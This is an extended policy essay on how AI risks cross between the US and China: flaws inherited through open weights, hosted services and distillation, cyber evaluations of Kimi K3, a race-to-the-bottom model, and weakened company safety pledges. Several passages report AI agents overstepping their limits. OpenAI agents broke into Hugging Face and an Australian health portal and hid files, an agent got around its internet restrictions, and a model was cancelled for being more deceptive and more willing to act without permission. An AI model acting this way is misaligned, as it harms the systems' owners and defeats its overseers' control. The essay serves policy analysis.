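After an accident, a company can still limit the damage by telling those affected and help others avoid the same mistake by explaining what went wrong. OpenAI's record on this is better than its record in the weeks before the break-in. Its monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, its staff made the connection with Hugging Face on July 20, and it announced its involvement the next day. In August it published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the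 models' behavior.

The response still had a weakness, which was that for several days the victim knew more about the intrusion than the company whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, made it public on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and also went to the police. Another case came out later, when Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

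No comparable accident at a Chinese laboratory is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, doubts that the public would hear of such an accident. Since 2025 China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but like the United States it has no general rule that they must tell the public. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases. In the OpenAI case, the victim gave the first public warning. A Chinese victim would also have to report to the authorities, who could keep the matter quiet.

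## How the flaws of one country's models reach users elsewhere

Most people outside the United States and China encounter a developer's mistakes by using its products, unlike Hugging Face, which had not adopted the OpenAI agents that broke into its servers. Inheritance is this spread of flaws through use. Whoever adopts a model or service takes on its flaws along with its abilities. The adopter may have done nothing wrong and may not know about the flaws. Flaws can spread through downloaded weights, hosted services or distillation, and these routes differ mainly in who can repair the flaws afterward.

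### Downloaded weights

Flaws in an open-weight model usually reach users through several steps. A developer trains the model, decides what it should refuse and uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face. Other people download it. Some compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and others fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. A company then builds the adapted model into a product, and its customers may see only the product's name. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese one, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Singapore's national AI program decided to build its flagship language model on Alibaba's Qwen3.

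A single model can also be built from work done in both countries. DeepSeek trained a set of small models to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of its large R1 model, building some on Qwen and others on Llama, Meta's open-weight family. The Llama versions therefore combine an American base model with training on a Chinese model's output, and a hobbyist may have compressed the copy that a user runs. If that copy gives dangerous advice, it could be hard to work out where the flaw came from.

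Adopters don't have to keep every flaw. Meinhardt and colleagues note that people can remove the political censorship in Chinese models fairly easily. But safeguards can be just as easy to remove. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that a few dozen training examples can undo, in minutes, the fine-tuning that developers currently use to suppress harmful abilities.

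A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If it discovers a serious flaw, it can slow the flaw's spread by taking down the download page and publishing a better version, but everyone who has a copy must decide whether to replace it. A company with good engineers probably will. An abandoned product may have nobody left to update it, and a criminal who finds the flaw useful will keep the old version.

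### Hosted services

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Each fix protects all its customers in every country at once, without their having to do anything.

A bad update reaches all customers before most of them can test it, and they can't go back to the old version unless the provider still offers it. People used xAI's Grok to undress others in images. Because xAI runs the service, its weak filter exposed people wherever Grok was available, and xAI could have protected them with a better one.

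Customers of a hosted service also depend on the provider's government. In the summer of 2026 the United States briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which Rai (2026) mentions among American export controls in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Alibaba and DeepSeek control the data of people who use their apps, and that data may end up in China. Running a downloaded model on a trusted machine greatly reduces that risk, but the user no longer receives the provider's fixes.

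### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a capable "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer needs neither the teacher's weights nor its code, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

When a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, some safeguards don't carry over. The filters around a hosted model are separate software, so the training doesn't copy them. The new model could learn the original's refusals only if the developer leaves them in the training data, and a developer who wants a capable model has a reason to delete them. The new model may therefore gain much of the original's skill without most of its caution.

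The teacher's safeguards can also limit what the student can copy. If a filter blocks every request for a working cyberattack, the collected answers won't contain any. The student could still learn enough ordinary programming to help a hacker, so this protection is probably partial.

Distillation has become a dispute between the two governments. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, made the same accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. MeriTalk puts the alleged scale at billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.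 CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also alleged that the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests by several paths to evade access rules, "likely with Chinese government awareness," according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

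China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including American ones, use, and said that calling it an attack was a double standard. It promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July, Beijing had itself accused American developers of training on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

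The ministry disputes the facts by calling the charge groundless, and it disputes that the conduct would be wrong by arguing that it is common practice. The best evidence on the facts is probably in the account records of the American companies, which have an interest in the outcome. But the third premise doesn't depend on who is right. If distillation is as common as the ministry says, abilities are moving between companies and countries anyway, and the safety of each new model depends on what its developer adds after the copying.

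### What the adoption figures measure

Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1 percent of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American ones for 15.8 percent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. These figures appear to come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which studied the weekly download records of 851,000 models. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share over the past year at 41 percent. The American share for the same period was 36.5 percent, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*.

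The jump in China's share more likely comes from a difference in counting than from a sudden surge, because the American share also more than doubled and the two periods overlap by about six months. The later figures seem to leave out models with no clear home country, which would raise both countries' shares. Hugging Face says that such models, made by individuals or scattered groups, account for about half of all downloads over the past four years. China's lead over the United States changed much less than either country's share, from 8 percent more downloads to 12 percent more.

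China's lead in downloads is larger among language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of them and left out other kinds of model, such as image generators. By March 2026 the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, the American ones 723 million and the European ones 163 million.

None of these numbers counts users. Hugging Face records a download whenever a computer requests a model's files, so a program that fetches a fresh copy for every automated test can add thousands of downloads without adding one user. In an extreme case, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into numbers for search engines, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, while only 5,156 people had marked it as a favorite, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Company figures need even more care. Alibaba told reporters in August 2026 that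 its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, or about 500 million a month. Lambert and Brand had counted 153.6 million for Qwen in February. Alibaba's figure may cover more platforms or more kinds of models.

Download counts can also miss users. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for all its staff counts as one download, and copies from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, aren't counted. Lambert and Brand find that the other evidence on adoption mostly agrees with the download counts, so the ranking of countries is more reliable than the totals.

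OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to models hosted by many companies, provides a better measure of actual use. Among the ten most-used open models there each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. People who chose an open model on OpenRouter had mostly switched to Chinese ones, but the figures exclude closed models and don't measure Chinese models' share of AI use worldwide.

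The most relevant count for the inheritance of flaws is the number of derivatives, which are models that other people have made from an existing one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 100,000 in March 2026. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 that month, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that put the number at 151,448 by August, with 180 to 210 new derivatives appearing each day.

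Many derivatives are essentially the original model in different packaging. For example, Hugging Face found 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Most models on the site, of any kind, have fewer than 200 downloads. Lambert and Brand excluded such conversions and anything with five downloads or fewer, and still found that 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Qwen. A flaw in a popular Qwen model could therefore turn up in thousands of others, though how many would keep it is unknown.

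Models with under 1 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) account for 83 percent of all-time downloads, while models with over 100 billion account for 1 percent. Few people can run a frontier model themselves, so most users rely on a company that hosts one. Download counts are therefore a very poor measure of how widely the flaws of the most capable models have spread.

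### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how a weakness can pass from a hosted service into open weights. The Beijing-based company released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27, which gave it up to eleven days to reconsider. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 was the largest open model in the world, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

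On July 23, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint study of the model's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two main tests. ExploitBench consists of 41 known weaknesses in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. A model tries to turn each weakness into a working attack and earns credit for every stage it reaches, up to being able to run any program on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones," is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench scores below are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

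| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Weaknesses taken to the last stage (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven. So the best open-weight model was now better than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the frontier.

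The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. Since the weights were not yet public, the institutes were presumably testing a hosted version close to what Moonshot had released, so the weakness existed before any outsider could have modified the model.

The study doesn't compare Kimi K3's safeguards with American ones, because the institutes switched off the closed American models' service-level safeguards to measure what those models could do at their best. The public versions have those safeguards on, and other tests suggest they make a difference, but this study didn't measure how much.

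The test also can't show how much harm Kimi K3 will do. The simulated network had no defenders and a path deliberately built in for the attacker, triggering an alarm carried no penalty, and the testers gave the model its initial access. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and provides initial access. Plenty of real organizations probably have systems like that. Four closed models had already completed the same attack, but people would soon be able to use Kimi K3 without a provider monitoring them. Nobody knows how many attackers had lacked a good alternative.

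Moonshot published the weights on July 27. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, describes a 1.56-terabyte download and reports that seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter. If Moonshot improves the filters on its own service, customers of the other hosts won't benefit unless those hosts do the same. Moonshot has some influence over them because its license requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially. It could make safeguards a condition of that agreement, but this wouldn't stop a criminal with a private copy.

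Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, saying it trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that this might explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 could hardly have learned those skills from Claude's answers. If so, Anthropic's safeguards did some good in another country's model. But the scores don't establish this, and a simpler explanation is that Kimi K3 came out too soon to have caught up. AISI dates one of the largest jumps in the hacking skills of closed models to April 2026, three months before Kimi K3's release, and open models usually take four to seven months to catch up.

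### The case for open weights

Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones. In AISI's tests, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The open models were months newer than the closed ones they roughly matched, which accounts for some of the difference. With an open model, a hospital, a small software company or an attacker could do a lot more on the same budget.

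A second benefit is independence. The owner of a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that the developer will change it, discontinue it or lose permission to sell it abroad, which the Fable 5 ban made a practical concern. Governments can adapt the model to their own languages and laws and run it on machines in their own country. Many adopters are less independent, however. Huawei sells DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa, and a customer there depends on a Chinese provider instead of an American one.

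Open weights also let outside researchers look inside a model, which some safety research requires. Hugging Face found another advantage while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. When its staff tried to analyze the captured attack code with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers instead. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that they used it to decrypt files the agents had hidden on public services. GLM-5.2 helps with hacking, which is a flaw when the user is a criminal but was useful to the victim in this case.

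Poorer countries may have the most to gain from free models, since a free model that is good enough may be worth more to a local company than a better one it can't afford. Meinhardt and colleagues expect affordability and dependable access to matter more to such adopters than small gains in performance.

Most of these substantial benefits don't require a developer to publish its most capable model immediately. Small models make up most downloads, run on cheap hardware, and are generally the least dangerous. A 1.56-terabyte model is of little direct use to a small company in a poor country, which would have to rent it from a host anyway. There are exceptions, since Cursor needed a large model to build on, and competition among independent hosts can keep prices down. But holding back a few dangerous models would preserve most of the value of openness.

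In doubtful cases, a developer has reason to offer a hosted service before publishing a model's weights, because publication can't be reversed. Suppose publication would bring users an extra $100 million in benefits per month, and three months of testing would have a 2 percent chance of uncovering a danger that would otherwise cause $20 billion in losses. Waiting costs $300 million and prevents $400 million in expected losses, so it is worthwhile. If the chance is only 1 percent, waiting prevents $200 million in expected losses and isn't worthwhile. This calculation ignores the benefits lost if the developer never publishes after testing. The extra benefit of publication is smaller than it may seem, because customers can use the hosted version in the meantime.

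Delaying a model's release is useful only if somebody tests the model in the meantime and the developer is prepared to act on the results. Outside researchers who find a flaw after publication can only warn people about it. UK AISI therefore recommends giving auditors full access before release, so that they can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and measure the worst it can do. *Beyond the Binary* proposes basing each model's openness on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, which would allow many models to be fully open and keep some restricted.

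A developer can also try to make a model safe to publish by removing dangerous material from its training data. In a joint experiment by UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defenses added after training, with little loss of performance. The method is promising for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is limited enough that a developer can try to filter it out. It is probably less promising for hacking, because good programmers need much of the same knowledge as hackers.

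### Reach and harm

A flaw's reach is the number of people and systems exposed to it. Its harm depends on whether anyone triggers it, what they can then do, and how well the target is protected. How harm relates to reach varies with the kind of flaw.

An AI agent that is easy to hijack mainly endangers the people who use it, so ten times as many users means roughly ten times as many possible victims. These users also have a reason to fix the problem or switch to another model. If a model readily helps with cyberattacks, the victims may never have used it, and the attacker doesn't want it fixed. Adoption figures matter less for this risk, because a single copy used by a capable criminal could do more damage than a million copies used in offices. A country that bans Chinese models could still be attacked with one, and the same is true of American models whose weights are public.

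Harm from AI has certainly crossed borders, but not always because people inherited a model's flaws by adopting it. The operators of Australia's health portal, for example, had not adopted the OpenAI agent that broke into it in the breach Australia reported. Grok's image tool is closer to a case of inheritance, because its users abroad had adopted a service with weak safeguards, and it probably had victims there too.

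The evidence for harm from downloaded or distilled models is weaker. The studies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 tested what the models could do, and neither traces an actual loss in another country to a weakness inherited from them. As of December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues had found no verified case of a deliberate backdoor, a hidden way for a developer or government to control a model after release. This is some reassurance, but investigators would have trouble recognizing many cases of harm, because an attacker who runs a model on a private machine leaves no record with its developer, and the victim can't see which model was used.

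## How rivals and governments lower their precautions to match one another

A developer's low standards can affect companies and governments that never use its models. If one company saves a month by skipping a test, competitors that still run it fall a month behind. In competitive matching, an actor lowers its precautions because a competitor has done so or seems about to. This differs from imitation, in which an actor copies a practice because a leader has made it normal, even if the practice gives nobody an advantage.

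### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of competitive matching, in which teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

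A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much it minds the other winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can only win by choosing a level below s − d, since it has to make up the whole lead by taking risks. It has two options:

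- **Stay behind.** The leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the follower, so the expected value is s(1 − e).
- **Undercut.** The follower sets its safety just below s − d and wins. It succeeds with about that probability, so the expected value is roughly s − d.

Undercutting is better when s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking undercutting, so it chooses s = d/e, or s = 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

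| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

In the second row, if the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning would be worth 0.8 to the follower and staying behind 0.6, so it would undercut the leader. When the leader drops to 0.5, both options are worth 0.3 and the follower has no reason to undercut. At full enmity, staying behind is worth nothing to the follower, so it would accept almost any risk to win. The leader then has to drop to 0.2, at which point the follower cannot cut its own safety far enough to win.

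The leader in this model cuts its precautions before the follower acts, because the follower might undercut it. Both teams would prefer a safer race, and neither is malicious.

The lead is measured in the same units as safety, so it is large or small only relative to the time that precautions take. If skipping every precaution would save a developer ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it has a close rival takes more risks. With two teams, capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and full enmity, their formulas give an average disaster risk of 67 percent if capabilities are public and 50 percent if neither team knows even its own. At an enmity of 0.4, the figures are 35 percent and zero. This is a reason for caution about publishing capability results,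 but not about publishing how well a company's safeguards work. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important assumption is that the winner takes everything, so that only the first AI and the winner's precautions matter. In practice, several companies sell similar AI models at once, and one that comes out months late, like Kimi K3, can still do harm. Second place is also worth a lot of money, which suggests that enmity between companies is well below 1.

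The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down without improving its product. A participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that a team would have to make its AI safe in some respects for it to work at all. The discussion also included a suggestion to add a government regulator. The model has no regulator, courts or agreements between teams, and no second round in which a team could punish a rival for cutting corners.

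Because the model leaves all this out, its percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Leading American developers are often only weeks apart, so at full enmity the model predicts they would take almost no precautions, but they clearly take some. The direction of the effects is more believable. Precautions should weaken when rivals are close, when each cares a great deal about winning, and when cutting corners saves a lot of time.

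### The weakened pledges

Matching is easiest to see in the companies' safety frameworks, where several companies once promised to stop if a model became too dangerous. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises, some citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, so its finding is worth checking against the companies' own words.

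Anthropic is the clearest case. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't keep the risk of its models acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen." Anthropic therefore acted on what it expected its rivals to do, much like the leader in the model.

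The argument that a careful developer should stay in the lead has some force. Suppose such a developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it leads the field, and its rival would have a 10 percent chance. A pause that only hands the lead to the rival makes the world less safe. But by the same reasoning, the careful developer could cut its precautions until its own risk reached 9 percent and still claim that the world was better off with it in the lead. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can argue this way, and most companies probably think they are.

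Competition was also only part of the explanation. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests couldn't clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest protections were beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against theft of model weights "currently not possible." A company that drops a promise because it can't keep it isn't lowering its precautions to match a rival's. The original promise was also somewhat less firm than it looked. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says earlier versions of the policy always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

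OpenAI made its change earlier, in April 2025. The 2023 version of its framework had a "critical" risk level, which *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, took to mean that OpenAI should stop training any model that reached it. The revised *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to add safeguards while it develops such a model. It also says that OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

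These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its precautions below everyone else's. They still let the least careful developer at the frontier determine how far OpenAI can lower them, and being slightly more careful than a very careless rival is a low standard. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it seems. If a dangerous model is already available, one more probably adds little risk, and five companies could each reach that conclusion about their own release even though the five releases together might add a lot.

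Meta's change is harder to judge. In its earlier framework, Meta (2025) promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk could not be reduced. In the corresponding sentence of the April 2026 replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises only to apply the measures listed for that threshold. Meta calls the new framework "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and in some ways it is. It covers loss of control, which the old one did not, and Meta says it would develop or deploy a dangerous model once it had validated safeguards for that model.

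The old framework also made Meta's precautions depend implicitly on its rivals. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model could have dropped out of the category if a rival released one that enabled the same attack. The new test is whether the model would "substantially contribute" to such an attack, which depends much less on what others have released. Meta may therefore have made its threshold less likely to loosen in response to rivals' releases, even as it made its promise to stop vaguer.

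The evidence of matching is thinnest for Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute urges the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments." The company has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, according to its *Frontier Safety*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. That view is consistent with matching, but it isn't a stated reason for any particular change.

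### Companies that slowed down anyway

Some of the same companies took precautions later in 2026 that set back their own work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of another kind on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its safety framework to include stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. In October it cancelled a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to act without permission.

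OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively. It also says it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to security incidents.

So competition hasn't made caution impossible, even among close rivals. But OpenAI acted after its own systems had failed in embarrassing ways, and a company with no recent accident may find it harder to justify a delay to its investors. The pauses also lasted only weeks or months, whereas the old pledges had no time limit.

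### Which competitor the companies mean

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's clause names a country. Anthropic refers to "other frontier AI developers" and OpenAI to "another frontier AI model developer," terms that could cover Chinese or American companies. But when OpenAI wrote to the American government in March 2025, it warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

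The race model suggests that domestic rivals affect day-to-day decisions more than foreign ones do, because they are closer behind. Suppose again that skipping all precautions saves ten months. If a Chinese rival is six months behind, the leader has a lead of 0.6 and can maintain a safety level of 0.6 even at full enmity. If an American rival is one month behind, the lead is only 0.1. With enmity of 0.4 between the two, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25, so this race is more dangerous despite the lower enmity.

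A lead of about a month is realistic. In October 2026, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, thezvi judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic already had a clear edge at the high end. No Chinese company was that close.

Chinese developers could still trigger OpenAI's clause, because it depends on a fixed level of danger and not on who is ahead. If a Chinese open-weight model without comparable safeguards reached that level six months after OpenAI, OpenAI could relax its protections for that kind of danger despite its comfortable lead.

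The companies' proposals also suggest they see much of the problem as domestic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company first, then common standards among companies in democratic countries, and only then global coordination. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, endorsed Amodei's call to pace development and said "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." If most of the pressure is domestic, American companies and regulators could relieve much of it without an agreement with China.

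### Deregulation in the name of the race

Governments can also match one another by dropping or postponing rules that might slow their own companies. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a national security policy. If both countries remove their safeguards, neither gains on the other and both become less safe. Likewise, in the race model, two teams that each give up 0.3 of safety remain as far apart as before.

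Abiri's evidence comes mostly from the United States. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that treated existing AI safeguards as a threat to "American technological leadership." At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian governments were using AI against other countries. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban did not become law. When Anthropic weakened its pledge in February 2026, it complained that federal policy still favored competitiveness and that safety had gained little support.

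These cases don't quite fit the definition of matching. American officials worried that China would catch up, but they did not say it had relaxed its rules, and China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States does. As in the race model, a government can feel pressure to lower its precautions when a rival is advancing quickly, even if the rival has not lowered its own.

Abiri argues that giving up regulation makes sense only if three premises hold.

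**The lead must last.** Abiri says it won't, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Such percentages mean little, for the same reason as Stanford's 2.7 percent. The time lag between the models is better evidence, and it has been only months. Distillation shortens it further. If the Institute for Progress's estimate is right, the United States might keep only half of any extra lead it gained by deregulating.

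But a short lead can still be valuable. Each American model loses its advantage within months, yet newer ones have kept the country ahead. And someone who expects AI to soon reach a threshold that gives the first country to cross it a permanent lead will value a few months highly. The disagreement over this premise is largely about whether such a threshold exists.

Abiri disputes the premise that regulation must slow companies down, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can even encourage innovation. The argument draws on research into environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. But AI companies might lose their position in six weeks, which car makers don't, and OpenAI's account of its September pause suggests that some precautions do create a real competitive disadvantage. Requirements to publish a safety framework or report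 an accident create a much smaller one. The premise is plausible for rules that would stop a training run but weak for most transparency rules, so it can't justify removing both.

**Going faster must make the country safer overall.** Abiri is most convincing on this point, at least about misuse. If an American company releases a model that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, foreign attackers can use it against Americans. Abiri expects the danger to grow from hacking and disinformation to weapons, and finally to systems that nobody can control. But some rules have little to do with these dangers, and a government could drop them without making its citizens less secure. Abiri also goes too far in claiming that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of uncontrollable AI, since companies can take precautions that the law doesn't require.

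Governments have also tightened rules during the race. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. An executive order the same month called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to the strongest models before their release. The suspension of one of the country's best models suggests that the government was not concerned only with speed.

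The order against Anthropic, however, was an export control, and export controls serve competition between countries as well as safety. Keeping a model away from foreigners protects a country's lead, but doesn't make the model less likely to deceive its users or escape from a test. Early access is closer to a safety rule, since officials can look for dangers before the public is exposed to them, but it is voluntary, so a company can decline.

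American states provide a better counterexample. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that are in force or soon will be. Anthropic notes that the Californian and New York laws, like the European Union's code of practice, push developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. China has also continued to regulate, introducing a duty to report serious cybersecurity incidents in 2025, when Washington was loosening its approach. The pressure to deregulate has affected American federal policy much more than policy in the states or China.

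### Matching and imitation

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks open models, has described how developers can come to imitate a less careful rival. When a reader of his newsletter, Interconnects, asked about the safety of Chinese and Western releases, Lambert replied that the faster pace of open releases had made releasing a model more normal, and that a developer could now say "well Qwen's model is less safe so we're probably good."

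That developer is using Qwen as a standard of acceptable risk, not worrying about losing customers to it, much as a tugboat owner might point to all the other tugs without radios. Lambert added that Chinese developers were not ignoring safety, that their models were only slightly less safe on various benchmarks, and that the most extreme risks had not materialized. Lambert was giving a well-informed impression and did not identify any company that reasoned this way.

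These two reasons for cutting a test call for different remedies. A company that cut it to keep up with a rival should be willing to restore it if the rival does the same. If the company dropped the test because nobody else runs it, it may not restore it even after its rival has gone out of business. It needs a better example to follow, or a customer or regulator who asks why the test is missing.

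Good practices can spread by imitation too. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top," and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies also copied Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. Legislators later wrote parts of these voluntary frameworks into law.

The reason the pledges then weakened is less clear. Each company may have been responding to competition, or OpenAI's revision, which came first, may have made Anthropic's and Meta's seem more acceptable. Or the companies may have acted independently, because models were approaching the danger thresholds and promises that had required nothing of them in 2023 were about to become burdensome for all of them at once. Anthropic's explanation supports the first and third possibilities, and there is no direct evidence of imitation.

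### Do customers reward caution?

Companies have commercial reasons to be careful. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about what it has done, and Altman described cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra as a normal business decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. In the race model, some precautions would therefore raise a team's score, and rivals couldn't gain by skipping them.

Market pressure is less effective at encouraging precautions when the people harmed aren't customers, as when a model helps someone make a weapon. Filters against such misuse sometimes block legitimate work, so customers may prefer a model without them. Customers also can't see how well a company isolates its unreleased models. Competition is therefore likely to weaken protections for non-users sooner than protections for users, and non-users include most people in other countries.

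Mistral defends leaving controls to its customers, telling Axios that they can build whatever their situation requires because its models have open weights. This approach does not restrain customers who want no controls.

### Is China a pretext?

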